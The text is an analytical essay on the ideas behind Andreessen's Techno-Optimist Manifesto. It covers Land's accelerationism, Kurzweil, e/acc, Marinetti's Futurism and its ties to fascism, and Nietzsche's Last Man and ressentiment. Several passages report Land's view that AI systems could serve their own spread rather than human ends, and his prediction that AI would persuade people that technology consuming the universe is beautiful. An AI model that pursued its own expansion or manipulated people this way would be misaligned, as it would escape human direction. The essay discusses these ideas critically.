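The exact phrase "techno-capital machine" appears in neither essay, and the subject index of *Fanged Noumena* has no entry for it. Land's phrase is "technocapital singularity". He may have used Andreessen's phrase in one of his many later blog posts, but Andreessen gives no reference. The change from "singularity" to "machine" matters a little, because a machine normally has an owner. The manifesto then calls the machine "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance", which is Andreessen's own cheerful gloss.

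The two men agree on more than their moods suggest:

| Question | Land, 1993–94 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Are markets a kind of intelligence? | Yes, the "immanent intelligence" of production | Yes, a "discovery machine", much as Hayek thought |
| Do technology and markets feed each other? | Yes | Yes |
| Will the loop settle down by itself? | No, it speeds up until human society dissolves | No, it "spirals continuously upward" |
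| Who drives it? | Nobody, and people carry out its work | People, by "conscious and deliberate propulsion" |
| Is the past a guide to where it leads? | No | Yes, "300 years of history" |
| Whom does it serve? | Itself | "It serves us" |

The journalist Max Read says that Andreessen gets Land exactly backwards, and on the last question that is plainly true. A more generous reading is that Andreessen knows what Land thinks and is correcting him. He writes that the machine "is not anti-human" and may even be "the most pro-human thing there is", and it would be odd to deny that it is anti-human unless someone had said it was. But he never says whom he is answering, and he may have had ordinary critics of technology in mind. Even if he was answering Land, a weaker form of Read's complaint still holds, because a reader who knows Land only from the manifesto will wrongly think that Land promises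 abundance.

Andreessen thinks the machine serves people for mostly economic reasons. Prices fall, buyers benefit, and inventors keep only a small share of the gain. But these benefits depend on human customers. As long as firms need people to buy things, do the work and own the shares, they have to provide something people want in order to grow. Land bets that this need is temporary. Firms run by software could sell to one another and keep growing without making anybody better off.

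Land doesn't prove this, and he says little about how long law and ownership might keep people in charge. Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" gives a better answer than the manifesto does. It describes AI as code that people build, own and control, and points out that AI has not gone through the evolution that makes living things fight for survival. But four months later, he wrote in the manifesto that "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution." If markets select among AI systems as they select among firms, they will favor the systems that spread best, and serving people may not be the only way to spread.

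Equally important, Land and Andreessen disagree about whether the past is a guide to the future. Land writes that the future of a runaway process "derides all precedent", even while seeming to follow it. If he is right, we can infer little about the next stage from three centuries of rising wages. This is convenient for Land, because no amount of good news could then count against him. But it is also a problem for Andreessen, who expects an "intelligence takeoff" unlike anything before it, yet relies on the record of earlier machines as evidence that it will turn out well.

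### Kurzweil's happier loop

Andreessen turns to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, for the optimistic version of the loop. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which he set out around 2000, holds that each generation of technology helps build the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, it grows exponentially. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil thinks another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

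In Land's timetable, growth reaches infinity at a particular date. Exponential growth never does, but Kurzweil still gives a date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that by 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed all the human intelligence of his day. He expects people to share in this by merging with their machines, and insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human. Land would probably disagree, though they may differ less about what will happen than about whether to call the survivors people. Andreessen hints at a merger when he writes of people and machines forming "new cybernetic systems", but his examples, companies and networks, are much tamer.

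Kurzweil's law describes a pattern in past data and offers an explanation for it. The rising cost of new discoveries, which worries Noah Smith, could break that pattern. Andreessen seems to recognise that the law won't hold on its own, because he defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort "to ensure the fulfillment" of it. Land thinks no such effort is needed. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that society is losing its ability to make decisions and that "events increasingly just happen", and he compares the situation to "a brake failure".

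### Four meanings of one word

The British academic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2008 as a name for Land's view of capitalism as an unstoppable force, and people with very different aims soon adopted it. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued in a 2013 accelerationist manifesto that capitalism now holds technology back, and that the left should take over capitalism's infrastructure and put it to common use. Neo-Nazis use the word for terrorism meant to hasten the collapse of society. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used it that way in his manifesto. This version has no particular connection with technology, and nothing in Andreessen's essay resembles it.

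Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the fourth kind and the closest to Andreessen. Its name is a joke about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could wipe out humanity. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), a copy of an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, distinguishes Land from "terrorists and tech bros alike" because both groups treat acceleration as a weapon for their own purposes, whereas Land thinks it does not serve human purposes.

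### The three Twitter accounts

One of the three accounts on Andreessen's list, @BasedBeffJezos, belongs to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. He was still anonymous when Andreessen listed him; Forbes identified him in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. A second account, @bayeslord, is the pseudonym of another founder of e/acc. The two of them and two others wrote a May 2022 newsletter that contains the earliest known mention of the movement.

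@PessimistsArc, by contrast, is the account of Pessimists Archive, a project run by Louis Anslow that collects old newspaper stories about the dangers of bicycles, novels, radio and other novelties. Andreessen had already praised it in "Why AI Will Save the World". The clippings are funny and show that people often panic about harmless things, but they can't prove that a particular new fear is mistaken. Because the archive collects foolish alarms, it leaves out sensible ones, such as early warnings about leaded petrol.

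Verdon and his colleagues built e/acc on physics. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that absorb and disperse that energy well. Life may have begun this way.
2. Civilisation continues the same process, and markets are good at finding new sources of energy and new uses for it.
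3. People should therefore help civilisation to use more energy and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.
4. Artificial intelligence is the best way to get there, so governments should not slow it down.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. England's theory, if it is right, describes how matter behaves and gives nobody a duty to help. A forest fire also disperses energy very efficiently. The founders really want intelligence and consciousness to spread, as many people might, but they can't derive that goal from thermodynamics.

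The founders of e/acc also say that they have no special loyalty to biological life. They are content for consciousness to move into machines if it must do so to reach the stars. This puts e/acc between Land and Andreessen. Land expects humanity to disappear and finds the prospect thrilling, the founders of e/acc want minds to flourish whether or not they are human, and Andreessen promises that "All the machines work for us."

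Some of the links between Land, e/acc and Andreessen are documented. The e/acc founders wrote in 2022 of a "technocapital singularity", Land's phrase from the 1990s. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and in the manifesto he credits Land by name and lists two of the e/acc founders. Other links are reasonable guesses. Andreessen may have picked up Land's vocabulary from e/acc instead of from Land's books, which would explain why it reached him in such an optimistic form. His wish to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" resembles the Kardashev scale, without its astronomical context. But he leaves out e/acc's thermodynamics, and his enthusiasm for cheap energy could just as easily come from his views on nuclear power.

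Land has expressed support for e/acc, but this is weaker praise than it seems, because his theory suggests that capital will attract many enthusiasts who believe it serves them.

### Land's politics and the question of citing him

In 2012 Land published "The Dark Enlightenment", a long essay whose title became another name for the online movement neoreaction. The essay builds on the blog of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wants to replace democratic governments with states run as companies. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* treats Yarvin and Land as the two poles of the movement and calls Land "in many ways more interesting". According to Kritik Bakış, Land regards democracy since the Enlightenment as a constant transfer of resources from productive people to unproductive ones.

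He has also written a good deal about race. His 2014 blog post "Hyper-Racism" predicts that successful people will increasingly marry one another and form a genetically separate elite, which he calls superior by the standards that already decide social status. In 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where he taught, ended its relationship with him over tweets about Muslims and immigrants. These views do not follow from his early work. In an essay from the late 1980s he connected apartheid with the way capitalism treats its workers, and the editors of *Fanged Noumena* read the essay as a call to dissolve nationalism and racism.

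Andreessen's defenders therefore have a fair case. He borrows an idea from the 1990s, and writers often borrow ideas from people whose politics they reject. His manifesto lists authoritarianism among its enemies, calls for strong liberal democracies and says technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion". He also openly disagrees with some of his other saints, so a place on the list can't mean he endorses everything a person has written.

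But Andreessen's list recommends Land's work as a whole, not just one idea. Anyone who follows that advice will soon find the neoreactionary essays, and even the earlier ones show little optimism about people. Kritik Bakış also reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher", though without saying when or where. None of this shows that he shares Land's views on race, and nothing in the manifesto suggests that he does. But his recommendation suggests that those views didn't bother him enough to add a warning.

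Land's politics may follow from a premise that Andreessen shares. If nothing must slow the loop down, then voters who want to slow it down are a problem. Land accepted that conclusion and gave up on democracy. Andreessen wants both endless acceleration and liberal democracy, but he doesn't explain in the manifesto what should happen when a majority votes to slow down. He could consistently say that he would try to persuade them and accept the result if he failed. That would be a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the deaths that follow from slower AI "a form of murder".

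Since the manifesto appeared, Land has become much better known. In October 2025 Tucker Carlson and a guest discussed his ideas about AI for nearly half an hour on Carlson's show. In February 2026 about a hundred people welcomed him to San Francisco at a mansion party hosted by David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney. According to Kritik Bakış, some guests worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Land evidently still does not believe that technology serves us. When the musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct AI towards human ends, he predicted that it would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

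Andreessen's firm, a16z, has also discussed Land on its podcast. The episode featured two of the firm's partners and the chief technology officer of its crypto arm, and a16z introduces Land as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". The firm now uses Land's politics to promote Land, whatever Andreessen had in mind in 2023.

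## Struggle and the Last Man: Marinetti, Nietzsche and the charge of fascism

Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded Futurism in 1909 and helped found Italian fascism ten years later. Apart from Land, he is the patron saint whose politics have caused Andreessen the most trouble. Andreessen uses Marinetti to praise struggle and Nietzsche to describe what people become without it.

### One changed word

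Marinetti, a poet who grew up in Egypt and wrote much of his early work in French, launched Futurism in 1909 with *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, published on the front page of the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro*. He thought Italy was living off its ruins while cars and electric light transformed its cities. The manifesto opens with Marinetti chasing Death in his car until he swerves to avoid two cyclists and lands in a ditch. He climbs out covered in factory mud, delighted, and announces an eleven-point programme.

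Andreessen borrows the seventh point of Marinetti's manifesto. In an English translation that a New York college put online in 2018, Marinetti writes that "Beauty exists only in struggle", that every masterpiece is aggressive, and that poetry must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Andreessen uses the same words but replaces "Poetry" with "Technology". He credits only "a manifesto of a different time and place", and although Marinetti is in his list of patron saints, the list doesn't connect him with the quotation. The technology blog Global Nerdy (2023) identified the source within two days.

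Tech has become the new Futurist poetry, as Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) puts it. The substitution makes the sentence more alarming, because a poem can be violent only as a figure of speech, whereas a technology can really hurt people. But the target is still the unknown, which nobody can injure. The points around the seventh have human targets, and Andreessen leaves them out:

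| Subject | Marinetti, 1909 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| War | "the world's only hygiene" | Markets turn would-be warriors to peaceful work |
| Women | "scorn for woman", and a fight against feminism | Technology is indifferent to gender |
| The past | Destroy the museums, libraries and academies | "We owe the past, and the future" |
| The nation | Militarism and patriotism | A strong America among liberal democracies |
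| Machines | A racing car is more beautiful than a Greek statue | "The eros of the train, the car" |

Marinetti and Andreessen agree only about machines, though they share an optimistic mood. Subialka's *Futurism, Fascism, and the Art of War* (2015) quotes Marinetti's promise to create "an artificial optimism against a chronic pessimism", a phrase that would also suit Andreessen. But Marinetti wanted younger artists to throw the Futurists away at forty "like useless manuscripts", whereas Andreessen hopes to make the industrialists of the past proud.

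### Marinetti and Mussolini

Marinetti wanted war before he had anything to do with Benito Mussolini. He reported enthusiastically on Italy's invasion of Libya in 1911, and when Italy stayed neutral in 1914 he campaigned to bring it into the First World War. Donátková (2020), in *Futurism and the Birth of Fascism*, describes a performance of a Puccini opera in Milan in September 1914 at which Marinetti unfurled an Italian flag from the gallery while the painter Carlo Carrà tore up the Austrian colours. The Futurists burned an Austrian flag the next day, and Marinetti spent several days in prison. In April 1915 the Rome police arrested him at another pro-war demonstration, along with Mussolini. He later called that day crucial for his politics.

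In March 1919 Marinetti spoke beside Mussolini at the Milan meeting that founded the Fasci di Combattimento, the first fascist organisation. He and the syndicalist Alceste De Ambris usually get the credit for its programme, the Fascist Manifesto, which appeared in June. Readers who know only the later regime may be surprised that it demanded votes for women, proportional representation, an eight-hour day, a minimum wage and a tax on capital steep enough to amount to partial expropriation. Andreessen would presumably reject most of its economic demands.

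The alliance soon broke down. Marinetti wanted to expel the papacy from Italy, but Mussolini was starting to court the Church and the monarchy, so in 1920 Marinetti walked out of the Fascist congress in disgust. He returned to Mussolini's side after about three years out of politics. In 1929 he joined the new Academy of Italy, twenty years after calling for the destruction of "academies of every kind".

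Marinetti never persuaded Mussolini to make Futurism the official art of the state, but in 1938 he persuaded him to keep out a German exhibition of "degenerate" art. When Fascist writers attacked modern art as foreign and Jewish, he defended it, partly by arguing that Futurism had no Jews in it. The government still closed the journal that printed this defence. He volunteered for the war in Ethiopia and, at 65, for the Eastern Front. When he died in December 1944, in the rump state that Mussolini ran under German protection, he was writing poems in praise of one of its naval units. After his return, none of his quarrels with the regime made him leave it.

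### The charge of fascism

Critics who connect the manifesto with fascism tend to treat three claims as one: that Futurism helped produce fascism, that Andreessen shares Marinetti's taste for aggression, and that he endorses Marinetti by calling him a patron saint.

The claim about history is the easiest to establish. MacNett, in *The Fascist-Futurist Challenge to Liberal Modernity*, finds that some scholars think the link between Futurism and Fascism has been exaggerated, while others think it was real but temporary. Ernest Ialongo argues that Marinetti became more fascist over time, and Marinetti's later career supports him. Mussolini also adopted Futurist language, promising in 1923 a "government of speed" that would get rid of everything stagnant in Italy. One defence of Marinetti is that the movement he joined in 1919 made democratic demands and was very different from the later dictatorship.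 This defence is weak because he returned to Fascism after leaving it in 1920.

Marinetti's main contributions to fascism were nationalism, a cult of violence and the belief that war would cure Italy. Andreessen could share Marinetti's love of machines without accepting any of these.

Andreessen does openly share some of this taste for aggression. He lists "aggression" among his values, calls technologists "conquerors" and imagines them slaying dragons and "bringing home the spoils". An Atlantic article, summarised in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *The Rise of Techno-authoritarianism*, objects that this talk of adventure only excuses Silicon Valley's leaders from any civic duty beyond making things that enrich them. That is too harsh, because Andreessen also wants markets to pay for social welfare, though he does treat most talk of "social responsibility" as demoralising.

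Andreessen mostly directs his aggression at nature and ignorance. He writes that "the ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" into peaceful work. Marinetti believed almost the opposite, that war would rescue Italians from a comfortable life. The American philosopher William James is a closer match. In "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910), he proposed that young men serve in an army against nature, so they could learn a soldier's virtues without killing anyone.

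The manifesto isn't fascist by the historian Roger Griffin's definition, which describes fascism as a kind of ultra-nationalism built on a myth of national rebirth. Andreessen does tell a story of decline and rebirth, in which six decades of demoralisation give way to a new age of ambition, but without the ultra-nationalism. He wants America to be strong, but alongside its allies and as a liberal democracy. He names authoritarianism and statism as enemies, and he credits technology to "a virtual United Nations of talent".

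These declarations are good evidence of what Andreessen says he believes, but little guarantee of what his allies would do with power. The Fascist Manifesto promised wider voting rights, but Mussolini's government later abolished free elections. The blog Third Bit (2026) argues that technology billionaires think, as authoritarian movements always do, that they alone can lead everyone into a brighter future, and that they also control the platforms on which much of the world communicates. This is a reasonable worry about billionaires, but it doesn't describe the manifesto, which says that anyone with "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop" can contribute. A fairer criticism of the text is that Andreessen attacks experts as "unelected, and unaccountable" without acknowledging that venture capitalists are unelected too.

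Marinetti's place on the list doesn't prove that Andreessen agrees with him, any more than Land's does. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, who went to prison in 1918 for writing against the war that Marinetti had campaigned for Italy to join. But readers who follow Andreessen's recommendation will find the worst of Marinetti's politics just two points further down the same page of his manifesto, while they would have to move from Land's early essays to his later ones to find the worst of Land's.

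The manifesto would have been clearer with a sentence on why it cites Marinetti. Andreessen has discussed the manifesto at length in interviews, but he does not seem to have explained the citation publicly. He may have liked the line or enjoyed the provocation. Either seems more likely than sympathy for fascism, since Andreessen contradicts so much of Marinetti's programme.

### Reactionary futurism

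The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein made a different criticism ten days after the manifesto appeared. In a column that New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) quotes at length, he called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism". He meant a reactionary's gloom about modern society combined with high hopes for the future, so his lowercase "futurism" doesn't depend on Marinetti.

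Klein agrees with Andreessen that governments have regulated nuclear power too heavily and that the left has trouble valuing individual achievement. But he finds it curious that Andreessen ignores the enormous progress in solar, wind and battery power, and suspects that this is because public policy helped produce it. He also thinks that Andreessen yearns for "a kind of person, not just a kind of technology". His most practical objection is that the manifesto's contempt will turn people against growth, so that it would be "accelerationist in affect" but slow progress in practice. This prediction may be wrong, but it should matter to anyone who wants faster progress in a democracy.

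Some journalists called the manifesto conservative or reactionary. The Upheaval's *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives* finds that label incoherent for a "full-throated hymn" to technology and progress, though it also considers Andreessen deeply confused. The disagreement is partly about what "reactionary" means. If it means wanting to bring back the past, the word hardly fits Andreessen, although he does want to revive an old attitude, since he says people "properly glorified" technology until recently. Third Bit, which cites Corey Robin's *The Reactionary Mind*, argues that the people it criticises want to restore a hierarchy and don't care about the past. Contempt for the past doesn't rule out serving a dictator, since Marinetti did both.

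Levin is more sympathetic than Klein. He welcomes the manifesto and Andreessen's earlier essay "It's Time to Build" as antidotes to the "willful paralysis" of elite culture, though he thinks Andreessen sometimes misses the deepest roots of the problem. Andreessen himself describes that paralysis through Nietzsche's figure of the Last Man.

### The Last Man

In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), Nietzsche's prophet comes down from his mountain and tells a crowd about the Übermensch, or superman, a being as far above humans as humans are above apes. The people have come to see a tightrope walker, and they laugh at Zarathustra. He tries to shame them by describing the most contemptible creature he can imagine, the Last Man, who wants only comfort, avoids anything difficult and believes he has invented happiness. The crowd shouts that it would like to be Last Men and that Zarathustra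 can keep his Übermensch.

Andreessen quotes much of the speech and concludes, "Our enemy is… that." He leaves out the crowd's reply and several lines about comfort. In one, the Last Men have left the places where life is hard because they need warmth. Others mention a little poison for pleasant dreams and small pleasures for the day and the night. Earlier in the manifesto, Andreessen lists indoor heating among technology's triumphs, and he ends his invitation to join the Techno-Optimists with "The water is warm."

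The abundance Andreessen promises may produce the Last Man he despises. He wants to make physical goods as cheap as pencils and use AI to solve people's problems. This programme would probably have appealed to the crowd in Nietzsche's market square, who ask Zarathustra to turn them into Last Men. Andreessen also admires Warhol's remark that all Cokes are the same, yet he quotes Nietzsche's scorn for a world in which "Everyone wants the same".

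The best reply is that comfort allows people to become Last Men but doesn't force them to. Andreessen hopes that abundance will give people more choice about how to live. He rates the satisfaction of building something above wealth and fame, and praises what the Greeks called *eudaimonia* through *arete*, or "flourishing through excellence". Many people with everything they need still climb mountains or learn the cello. Nietzsche wrote *Zarathustra* on a pension from the University of Basel. That example supports Andreessen's hopes for abundance, but counts against his claim that a basic income would turn people into farm animals.

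Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) also supports Andreessen. It draws on Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born French philosopher who thought history would end in a "universal and homogeneous state" that recognised everyone equally. Andreessen lists this state among his enemies. Fukuyama worried that people in rich democracies would become Last Men, or would grow so bored that they went back to fighting. He thought business was one of the safer outlets for people who want to be recognised as superior, which is close to Andreessen's moral defence of markets.

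The reply works better for entrepreneurs than for their customers. Someone who starts a rocket company has plenty of struggle, while someone who uses a chatbot to avoid effort has less than before. Andreessen could say that everyone is free to build. But he also calls AI a "universal problem solver", and if he is right, builders may run short of problems too. People could still choose difficult things for their own sake, as chess players do. It is unclear whether most people would, and Nietzsche expected that they would not.

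### Ressentiment

Andreessen also borrows Nietzsche's idea of "ressentiment" to diagnose his critics. He says people captured by bad ideas suffer from it, and defines it as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives them mistaken values.

Nietzsche explains the idea in the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Aristocratic warriors call themselves good, meaning strong and noble, and call everyone else bad, meaning common. The weak hate the warriors but can't strike back, so they take an imaginary revenge by changing the values. They call the warriors evil and themselves good for being unlike them. They call their inability to retaliate forgiveness and their timidity humility. In Nietzsche's example, lambs understandably dislike birds of prey, and they conclude that whatever is least like a bird of prey must be good. Andreessen sides with the birds of prey when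 he writes, "We are the apex predator."

Andreessen's definition keeps the bitterness and the mistaken values but drops the powerlessness that produces them in Nietzsche's account. This matters because his main opponents aren't powerless. He accuses credentialed experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives". He could answer that Nietzsche also describes an "ascetic priest", who gains power by leading the resentful, and that regulators and ethicists are priests of this kind. But Nietzsche's priest tells sufferers that they are to blame for their pain. Andreessen, who says he brings "the good news", similarly offers to lead his critics out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

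A more basic objection is that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A man who envies a chemical company may still be right that it is poisoning the river. Nietzsche himself wrote in *The Gay Science* that even if a morality grew out of an error, this would not settle what it is worth.

A defender can reply that motives matter when people ask to be trusted. If critics would condemn a technology whatever the facts were, their condemnation is weak evidence against it. Andreessen also argues elsewhere in the manifesto that the Precautionary Principle would have blocked nearly all past progress, so he doesn't rely only on diagnosing his critics' motives. The point about motives is sound, but it applies equally to technology investors, who have billions of dollars staked on their beliefs, and it doesn't answer critics who give reasons that anyone can check.

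The diagnosis also fits some critics badly. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and he had little cause to resent the technology's success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year and answered the manifesto with counterarguments. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen responded by permanently blocking him on Twitter. Andreessen may have had other reasons for the block, but it was at odds with the manifesto's aim of helping critics out of their "labyrinth".

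### How Nietzschean are the supermen?

The section "Becoming Technological Supermen" contains less Nietzsche than its heading suggests. Nietzsche's Übermensch creates new values after the old religious ones have lost their authority, and can affirm all of life, including its suffering. Andreessen shares the wish for self-transformation and the admiration for risk. The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* quotes an older remark in which he described his investing as "funding imperial, will-to-power people", borrowing Nietzsche's term for the drive to grow and master.

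Nietzsche's Übermensch creates new values, but Andreessen's supermen take for granted that technology, growth and abundance are good, and their task is to supply more of them. They get a technical education, learn practical skills and work well in teams. Andreessen says that man was meant "to be useful", whereas Nietzsche regarded usefulness as a standard for the herd. Klein's phrase "the aesthetic of the Übermensch" is about right, since Andreessen adopts Nietzsche's style but leaves out most of his philosophy.

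Marinetti's superman fits the manifesto's heading "Becoming Technological Supermen" better than Nietzsche's does. Marinetti claimed that Nietzsche was too attached to ancient Greece, and around 1910 he imagined a "multiplied man" with replaceable parts, who would merge with his machines and be built for constant speed. He expected this man to be cruel, while Andreessen's supermen mostly need to be good at engineering.
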